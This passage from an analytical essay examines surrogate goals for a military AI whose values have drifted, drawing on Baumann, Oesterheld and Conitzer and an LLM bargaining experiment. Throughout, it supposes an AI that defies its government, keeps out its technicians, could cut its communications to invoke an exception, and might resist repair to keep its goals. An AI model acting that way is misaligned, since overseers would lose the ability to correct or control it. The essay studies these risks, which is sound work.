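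The residents may also get little protection in return, whereas under mutual deterrence the people at risk on each side can hope that the arrangement protects them from war. With the numbers in the table, the threat makes an AI that cares about the residents 35 percentage points less likely to advance, but each resident faces a 23.5 percent chance of dying in a strike on the city. The threat therefore improves the residents' own chances of survival only if an advance without it would have killed more than two-thirds of them. It could save lives overall and still leave the residents much worse off.

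The rival might say that the AI would be to blame for the deaths, since it had fair warning and advanced anyway. Walzer's point about the automatic computer also counters this claim, because people in the rival's government would have chosen the city and given the order. People in the home state would also bear some responsibility, because they gave an AI both an army and a reason to care about the residents without making sure that nobody could use that concern against the army.

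## Building an AI so that threats against it harm no one

If a military AI cares about the residents it protects, other countries have a reason to threaten them. Its makers could instead build an AI that doesn't care about the residents, and a rival that knew this would have little reason to threaten them. But if the AI later stopped obeying its government, concern for the residents might be all that kept it from shelling the port itself or parking its launchers between apartment blocks.

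A narrower value avoids part of the dilemma. An AI with only a rule against killing its own citizens would ignore the rival's threat and still wouldn't bomb the city. But once it had stopped taking orders, it would have no reason to shoot down a missile heading for the city, so it would be a poor choice to run air defence.

Another approach keeps the AI's concern for the people it protects and adds a surrogate goal, which gives threateners a harmless target. The table assumes that drift leaves these values intact.

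| What the designers build in | Could a threat to the city restrain the drifted AI? | How would it treat the residents? |
|---|---|---|
| Concern for the residents | Yes, if the concern is strong enough | It would try to keep them alive |
| No concern | No | It would spare them only while they were useful |
| Only a rule against killing them | No | It wouldn't attack them or defend them |
| Concern and a surrogate goal | Yes, but the rival could threaten the harmless target instead | It would try to keep them alive |

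### The platinum sphere

Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea of surrogate goals in unpublished work in 2016, according to *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, a page by the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on preventing conflict between AI systems. Baumann coined the term a year later in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*.

In Baumann's example, Alice wants money but cares more about staying alive, and Bob threatens to kill her unless she pays him. Alice changes her own values so that she also dreads the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. Bob can now threaten to make the sphere instead. If Alice refuses and Bob carries out his threat, he makes a useless sphere and Alice stays alive. The change removes the worst outcome but doesn't prevent extortion, since the sphere now horrifies Alice and she may well pay to stop Bob from making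 it.

For the military AI, a missile fired into empty ocean could play the role of the sphere. The designers would train the AI to count a missile the rival fired there to carry out a threat as a loss equal to the destruction of the city. The AI with *w* = 8 counts the loss of 5 million residents as 40, so it would count the ocean strike as 40 too. If advancing raises the chance of an ocean strike from 0.1 to 0.4, the AI's expected loss rises by 12, which exceeds the gain of 10. It holds back, just as it would have done for the city. If it miscalculates and advances, any missile the rival fires to carry out the threat lands in empty ocean and kills no people.

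This works only if the ocean strike is harmless to the people the AI is meant to protect. The target would have to be far from shipping and coasts, and the warhead could not be nuclear, because fallout spreads. The goal also shouldn't interfere with the AI's ordinary work. An AI built to prevent every missile strike at sea might waste its aircraft on stopping other countries' missile tests. Baumann suggests a goal that becomes active only when somebody makes a threat, but the AI would then have to recognise threats, which are hard to tell apart from offers of trade.

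The ocean strike should also cost the rival about as much as the strike on the city. If it costs less, the rival will probably make more threats. If it costs more, the rival has no reason to switch from threatening the city, and might even threaten the city to stop the home state from installing the surrogate.

The AI must also give the two losses equal weight, though in practice the Center on Long-Term Risk's 2026 research agenda favours a surrogate that counts slightly more than the real goal, because a rival that found the two threats equally effective could still choose the city. Baumann prefers a surrogate without an upper limit. A rival that wanted to make a bigger threat could then threaten to fire more missiles into the sea, and would have less reason to threaten the city as well.

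Finally, the rival has to believe that the AI cares about the ocean. In *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, Baumann points out that observers learn what an agent values mostly by watching what it does. The rival would see the AI defend the city every day and never do anything for the ocean, so it would have good evidence that the AI cares about the city but none that it cares about the ocean. The AI could patrol the empty water to prove its sincerity, but that would waste aircraft on something chosen because it didn't matter.

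The home state could let the rival inspect the AI instead, though few armed forces would show an enemy how their air defence makes decisions. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) studies commitments that others can check after the event. That might help a state that faces many small crises, but it would help less before the first one. Disbelief does no extra harm, because the rival would threaten the city and the AI would react as it would have without the surrogate.

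### Two countries and a desert

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) formalized the idea in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*. In their example, two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, both want a desert where oil has been discovered. Each parliament lets a commission of experts decide whether to send the army to claim the desert or keep it at home for defence. If both countries send their armies, they fight a devastating war.

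Each parliament could instead tell its commission to raise no army, to send only the country's leader to claim the desert, and to treat a clash between the two leaders as if it were as bad as the war. The commissions then face the same choice as before, so they should demand or yield the desert exactly when they would have with armies. In the cases that would have led to war, the two leaders argue in the desert instead.

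Call the original game Γ and the altered one Γˢ. Let Π be the outcome that the representatives reach in each game, and let **u** list what that outcome is worth to each country by its own original values. The altered game is a safe Pareto improvement if

**u**(Π(Γˢ)) ≥ **u**(Π(Γ))

for every player, with certainty. Nobody has to estimate how likely the war was, or agree on a fair way to divide the oil. The guarantee rests on two assumptions about the representatives. They ignore any option that is worse than another whatever the other side does, and they play two games the same way if the games differ only in their labels.

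The desert plan needs both countries, because if only one raised an army, it could invade the other. Each parliament therefore makes its instruction conditional on the other's. The ocean target needs less cooperation, because the home state could install it alone and the rival would only have to notice that it had an easier way to get the same result. Oesterheld and Conitzer call a change by one side a unilateral improvement.

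A surrogate goal leaves the rival with as much leverage as before, so the rival has less reason to punish the state than if the state committed its AI to ignore all threats. Oesterheld and Conitzer argue that people often retaliate against commitments that leave them worse off. In experiments with the ultimatum game, where one player proposes how to split a sum and the other can reject the offer so that both get nothing, people often settle on an equal split, although theory predicts that the second player will accept even a tiny share.

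Another kind of safe Pareto improvement changes what happens after bargaining fails. Both sides make the demands they would have made anyway. If the demands clash, each side proposes a less destructive outcome, and they adopt it if the proposals match. In the border crisis, this could be a battle between the two air forces that spares every city. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) examines how far such commitments reduce the harm from failed bargaining. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, the paper's version leaves no party worse off than if it had given in completely. But it assumes that each side can check how the other would have behaved under different commitments. A rival and an AI that has just defied its own government are unlikely to have that access to each other.

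### Teaching a language model to fear burnt money

The assumption that two games with the same structure are played the same way is easy to doubt here, because an AI capable of running an air force would know that the ocean was a decoy and might not take the threat seriously. In April 2026, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues published *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, apparently the first experiment on whether language models can take a decoy seriously.

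GPT-4 wrote 101 scenarios, which people then reviewed twice and usually had to correct. The possible topics included threats between states, proxy war and military coups, but the example in the paper is about a restaurant. A fraudulent company threatens to spend money spreading damaging rumours about the restaurant unless the owner buys a listing in its directory. In the surrogate version, the company threatens to burn the same amount of its own money instead. Each scenario also had a version with a pointless threat, such as spending money on baking pineapple pizzas.

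The aim was a model that gave in to the money-burning threat exactly as often as it had given in to the ordinary one. Oesterheld and colleagues tried four methods:

- a prompt that explained surrogate goals and told the model to adopt one
- fine-tuning, which is further training on examples, so that the model answered surrogate threats as it would have answered ordinary ones
- a three-step procedure, in which one prompt detected a money-burning threat, another rewrote it as an ordinary threat, and a third asked for a response to the rewritten version
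- the same procedure with a model fine-tuned to do the rewriting

In the three-step procedure, the model decides whether to give in using a prompt that never mentions the decoy. If the first two steps work perfectly, the model has to respond to a threat against the decoy as it would to a real threat, because it can't tell the difference.

To score each method, the researchers squared the difference between the two rates of giving in and averaged the result over the scenarios. A model that gave in to 60 percent of ordinary threats and 70 percent of surrogate threats would have an error of 0.01. An error of 0.001 means a difference of about 3 percentage points. The researchers asked for only 20 answers per scenario, so they corrected for chance. Without the correction, two models that each had a 50 percent chance of giving in would show an average error of 0.025, as if they differed by 16 points.

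Fine-tuning came closest to the target, followed closely by the three-step procedure. The simple prompt did much worse. This order held across the models tested, though GPT-3.5 refused to rewrite threats so often that the researchers had usable three-step answers for only 55 of the 101 scenarios.

A surrogate goal should also leave the rest of the model's behaviour unchanged. To test this, the researchers had GPT-4 write a second set of scenarios, in which money might burn but nobody was making a threat, and kept 1,216 after filtering. The table gives the average change in how often a model acted to save the money.

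| Method | Change in behaviour when there was no threat |
|---|---|
| Three-step procedure | 1 to 5 percentage points at most, depending on the model |
| Simple prompt, with written reasoning | A little over 5 points |
| Fine-tuning | About 9 points |
| Simple prompt, without written reasoning | More than 10 points |

The three-step procedure and fine-tuning had almost no effect on tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding. The simple prompt made Claude 3 Opus much worse at some of these tests, mostly because the model refused more often. For an air defence system, the three-step procedure looks like the best of the four, since it leaves the model unchanged unless the first step detects a surrogate threat.

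The researchers had earlier found that models often gave in to the pointless threats, and that even strong models did so about as often as they gave in to real ones. They suspect that the models' training data contain few truly pointless threats. Someone who threatens to bake nine very salty loaves unless paid probably has some reason to think the threat will work. The researchers had to add instructions telling the models to ignore ineffective threats and give in to highly effective ones, so their own prompt partly produced the behaviour that the surrogate had to match. An armed force that skipped this step could end up with an AI that gave in to any threat.

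The experiment is also a weak guide to current systems. The researchers fine-tuned a version of GPT-3.5 from November 2023, and the other models, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, are also several generations old. Newer models would probably follow the instructions better, but they may not understand the idea. The Center on Long-Term Risk reports that current models are mostly poor at reasoning about safe Pareto improvements, even with a lot of background material.

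More importantly, the experiment had no threatener. It tested whether a target would respond equally to two threats, and somebody else had already decided which one the target would face. It did not test whether a hostile government would choose to threaten the ocean.

### How many lives a surrogate might save

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the rival threatens to kill everyone in a city of 5 million. The AI has a 30 percent chance of refusing, and if it refuses, the rival has a 50 percent chance of carrying out the threat. Each threat then causes 0.3 × 0.5 × 5 million = 750,000 expected deaths. If a surrogate diverts 80 percent of threats to the ocean, expected deaths fall to 150,000 per threat.

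But if threats become five times as common and 80 percent of them still target the ocean, expected deaths are back at 750,000. (This ignores that a city can be destroyed only once.) However, a government that makes threats only because firing into the ocean carries little risk will presumably threaten the ocean, and those extra threats would kill nobody. The gain disappears only if the surrogate also leads to more threats against cities. That could happen if other countries heard that the AI gives way under pressure but never heard about the ocean, or didn't believe that threatening it would work.

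Baumann's *Surrogate goals and private information* (2019) examines what it takes to divert a threat when the rival knows its own costs and the AI's designers don't. Let *p* be the chance that the rival carries out a threat and *T* the harm to the original goal if it does. Let *θ*ₛ and *θ*ₒ be what the rival gains or loses by carrying out a threat against the surrogate and the original. The rival chooses the surrogate when *θ*ₛ is larger, so the average benefit per threat is

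*p* × *T* × P(*θ*ₛ > *θ*ₒ).

With the numbers above, that is 0.15 × 5 million × 0.8, or 600,000 lives. The designers can increase the last term by lowering the rival's cost of carrying out a threat against the surrogate, but a lower cost also lets the rival hold out for a larger concession. In Baumann's example, both costs are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The table shows three cases calculated from the formulas.

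| Average cost advantage of the surrogate | Threats diverted | Expected deaths per threat | Loss of bargaining power, compared with the first row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 375,000 | 1 |
| 1.19 | 80% | 150,000 | 2.4 times |
| 2.33 | 95% | 37,500 | 4.2 times |

Even if targeting the surrogate has the same disadvantages for the rival, on average, as targeting the city, the surrogate diverts only half the threats, because half the time the rival has some private reason to prefer the city. Raising the share of threats diverted from 80 to 95 percent saves another 112,500 expected lives per threat, but the AI has to concede more to achieve this. With this many lives at stake, the larger concession would probably be worthwhile, unless the rival uses its extra leverage to demand something nearly as bad.

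If a rival would never threaten an AI that is indifferent to the people it was built to protect, leaving out concern for them saves 750,000 expected lives per threat. Leaving it out is the better choice only if, without that concern, the drifted AI's own operations would kill fewer extra people than that. With a surrogate that diverts 80 percent of threats, leaving the concern out would save only 150,000 expected lives per threat, so the case for building it in becomes much stronger.

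### When striking the city risks retaliation

If the rival struck the city, the AI might retaliate and other governments might impose sanctions. A missile fired into the ocean would bring much less of either. The rival should therefore be willing to threaten the ocean, and the AI should find that threat easier to believe. If the chance of an ocean strike is 0.9 when the AI advances and 0.1 when it holds back, the threat restrains any AI with *w* above 2.5, compared with 6.67 for the threat to the city.

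In a border crisis, this would suit almost everyone, including the home government, which wants the advance to stop. But the rival could use the same easily made threat a week later to demand a province.

To prevent this, the designers could make the AI ignore ocean strikes in which the rival gives up too little. Suppose a strike on the city uses one missile and carries a 10 percent chance of retaliation as bad for the rival as losing 500 missiles. The rival's expected loss is equivalent to 51 missiles, so the AI should treat only an ocean barrage of about 51 missiles as equal to the loss of the city. A rival with ten missiles can't threaten a barrage that large, so it will go back to threatening the city. The rival could instead offer to burn money, as the company in the experiment did, or the designers could require a smaller barrage and accept more threats.

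The AI could also retaliate for ocean strikes as it would for a destroyed city, making the two equally risky for the rival. But then it would kill people over a strike that harmed no one. Oesterheld and colleagues, whose models could only give in or refuse, acknowledge a version of this problem. They say the matching response becomes unclear when the target can take countermeasures or a third party gets involved.

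Some rivals would rather threaten the city, however easy it was to threaten the ocean. One might want the city's factories destroyed. Another might suspect that the home government was lying about having lost control of the AI, and would threaten the city to put pressure on the government, not just the AI. Baumann describes the same difficulty in his example of Alice, whose relatives also want her to live but don't care about her sphere.

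The home state might also undermine the arrangement. If its generals knew that defying a threat would harm only seawater, they could train the AI to defy more threats. The rival would then find that ocean threats no longer worked and go back to threatening the city. The Center on Long-Term Risk treats this temptation to demand more as a central problem. It suggests that a surrogate may work only if an agent adopts it before making any other commitment about bargaining, so that whoever decides how firmly to resist already fears losing the surrogate.

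### What drift could do to the surrogate

An AI that has stopped obeying its government may also have lost its surrogate goal, its concern for the residents, or both.

| What survives drift | Threat to the ocean | Threat to the city |
|---|---|---|
| Concern and surrogate | Could restrain the AI | Could restrain the AI |
| Concern only | No effect | Could restrain the AI |
| Surrogate only | Could restrain the AI | No effect |
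| Neither | No effect | No effect |

If only the concern survives, the rival again has a reason to threaten the residents. It might threaten the ocean first, see the AI advance anyway, and then threaten the city. The same could happen if the AI still counted an ocean strike as a loss, but a smaller one. If the AI with *w* = 8 came to count an ocean strike as 20 instead of 40, the threat to the ocean would add only 6 to its expected losses, too little to outweigh a gain of 10, while the threat to the city would still add 12.

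If the AI's values drift so that it still cares about the surrogate but no longer cares whether the residents live, the rival can still restrain it by threatening the surrogate, without threatening any residents. A surrogate could therefore help restrain a drifted AI as well as protect the city. But every enemy of the home state could use the surrogate to restrain the AI, and the surrogate would not stop the AI from harming the residents itself.

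The surrogate seems more likely to disappear than the AI's concern for the people it protects. Nearly every exercise an air defence AI would run involves defending a city, while a surrogate matters only in the rare exercises that include a threat. With so few examples, the AI might misgeneralize and learn to back down whenever anyone mentions the ocean. The three-step procedure avoids this because it depends on software that rewrites threats before the AI sees them, rather than on the AI's values. But an AI that had kept its own technicians out could probably remove that software too.

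The AI might also have good reasons to drop the surrogate goal. Once it cares about keeping missiles out of the ocean, threats to fire them there work against it, and it could avoid such threats by deleting the goal or by adopting a second surrogate to protect the first. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who independently thought of a similar scheme, concluded that it fails for this kind of reason. Baumann thinks the problem is solvable, for instance by making the AI care about keeping its new values. That would be risky in a military AI, because an AI that values keeping its goals as an end in itself has a reason to resist the technicians who come to repair it.

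The Center on Long-Term Risk worries that strictly forbidding an AI to change its values without human approval could stop it from adopting a surrogate when it needs one, and suggests an exception for when it can't reach any humans. But an AI whose values had drifted could use that exception after cutting its own communications. Installing the surrogate before deployment and keeping the ban would be safer.

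Researchers could use the simulated country described earlier, in which a threat to an empty weapons range served as a control, to test how well a surrogate lasts. They would train another copy of the model to treat the range as equal to the city, retrain it until it ignored its government's orders, and then see which of the two threats still made it hold back.
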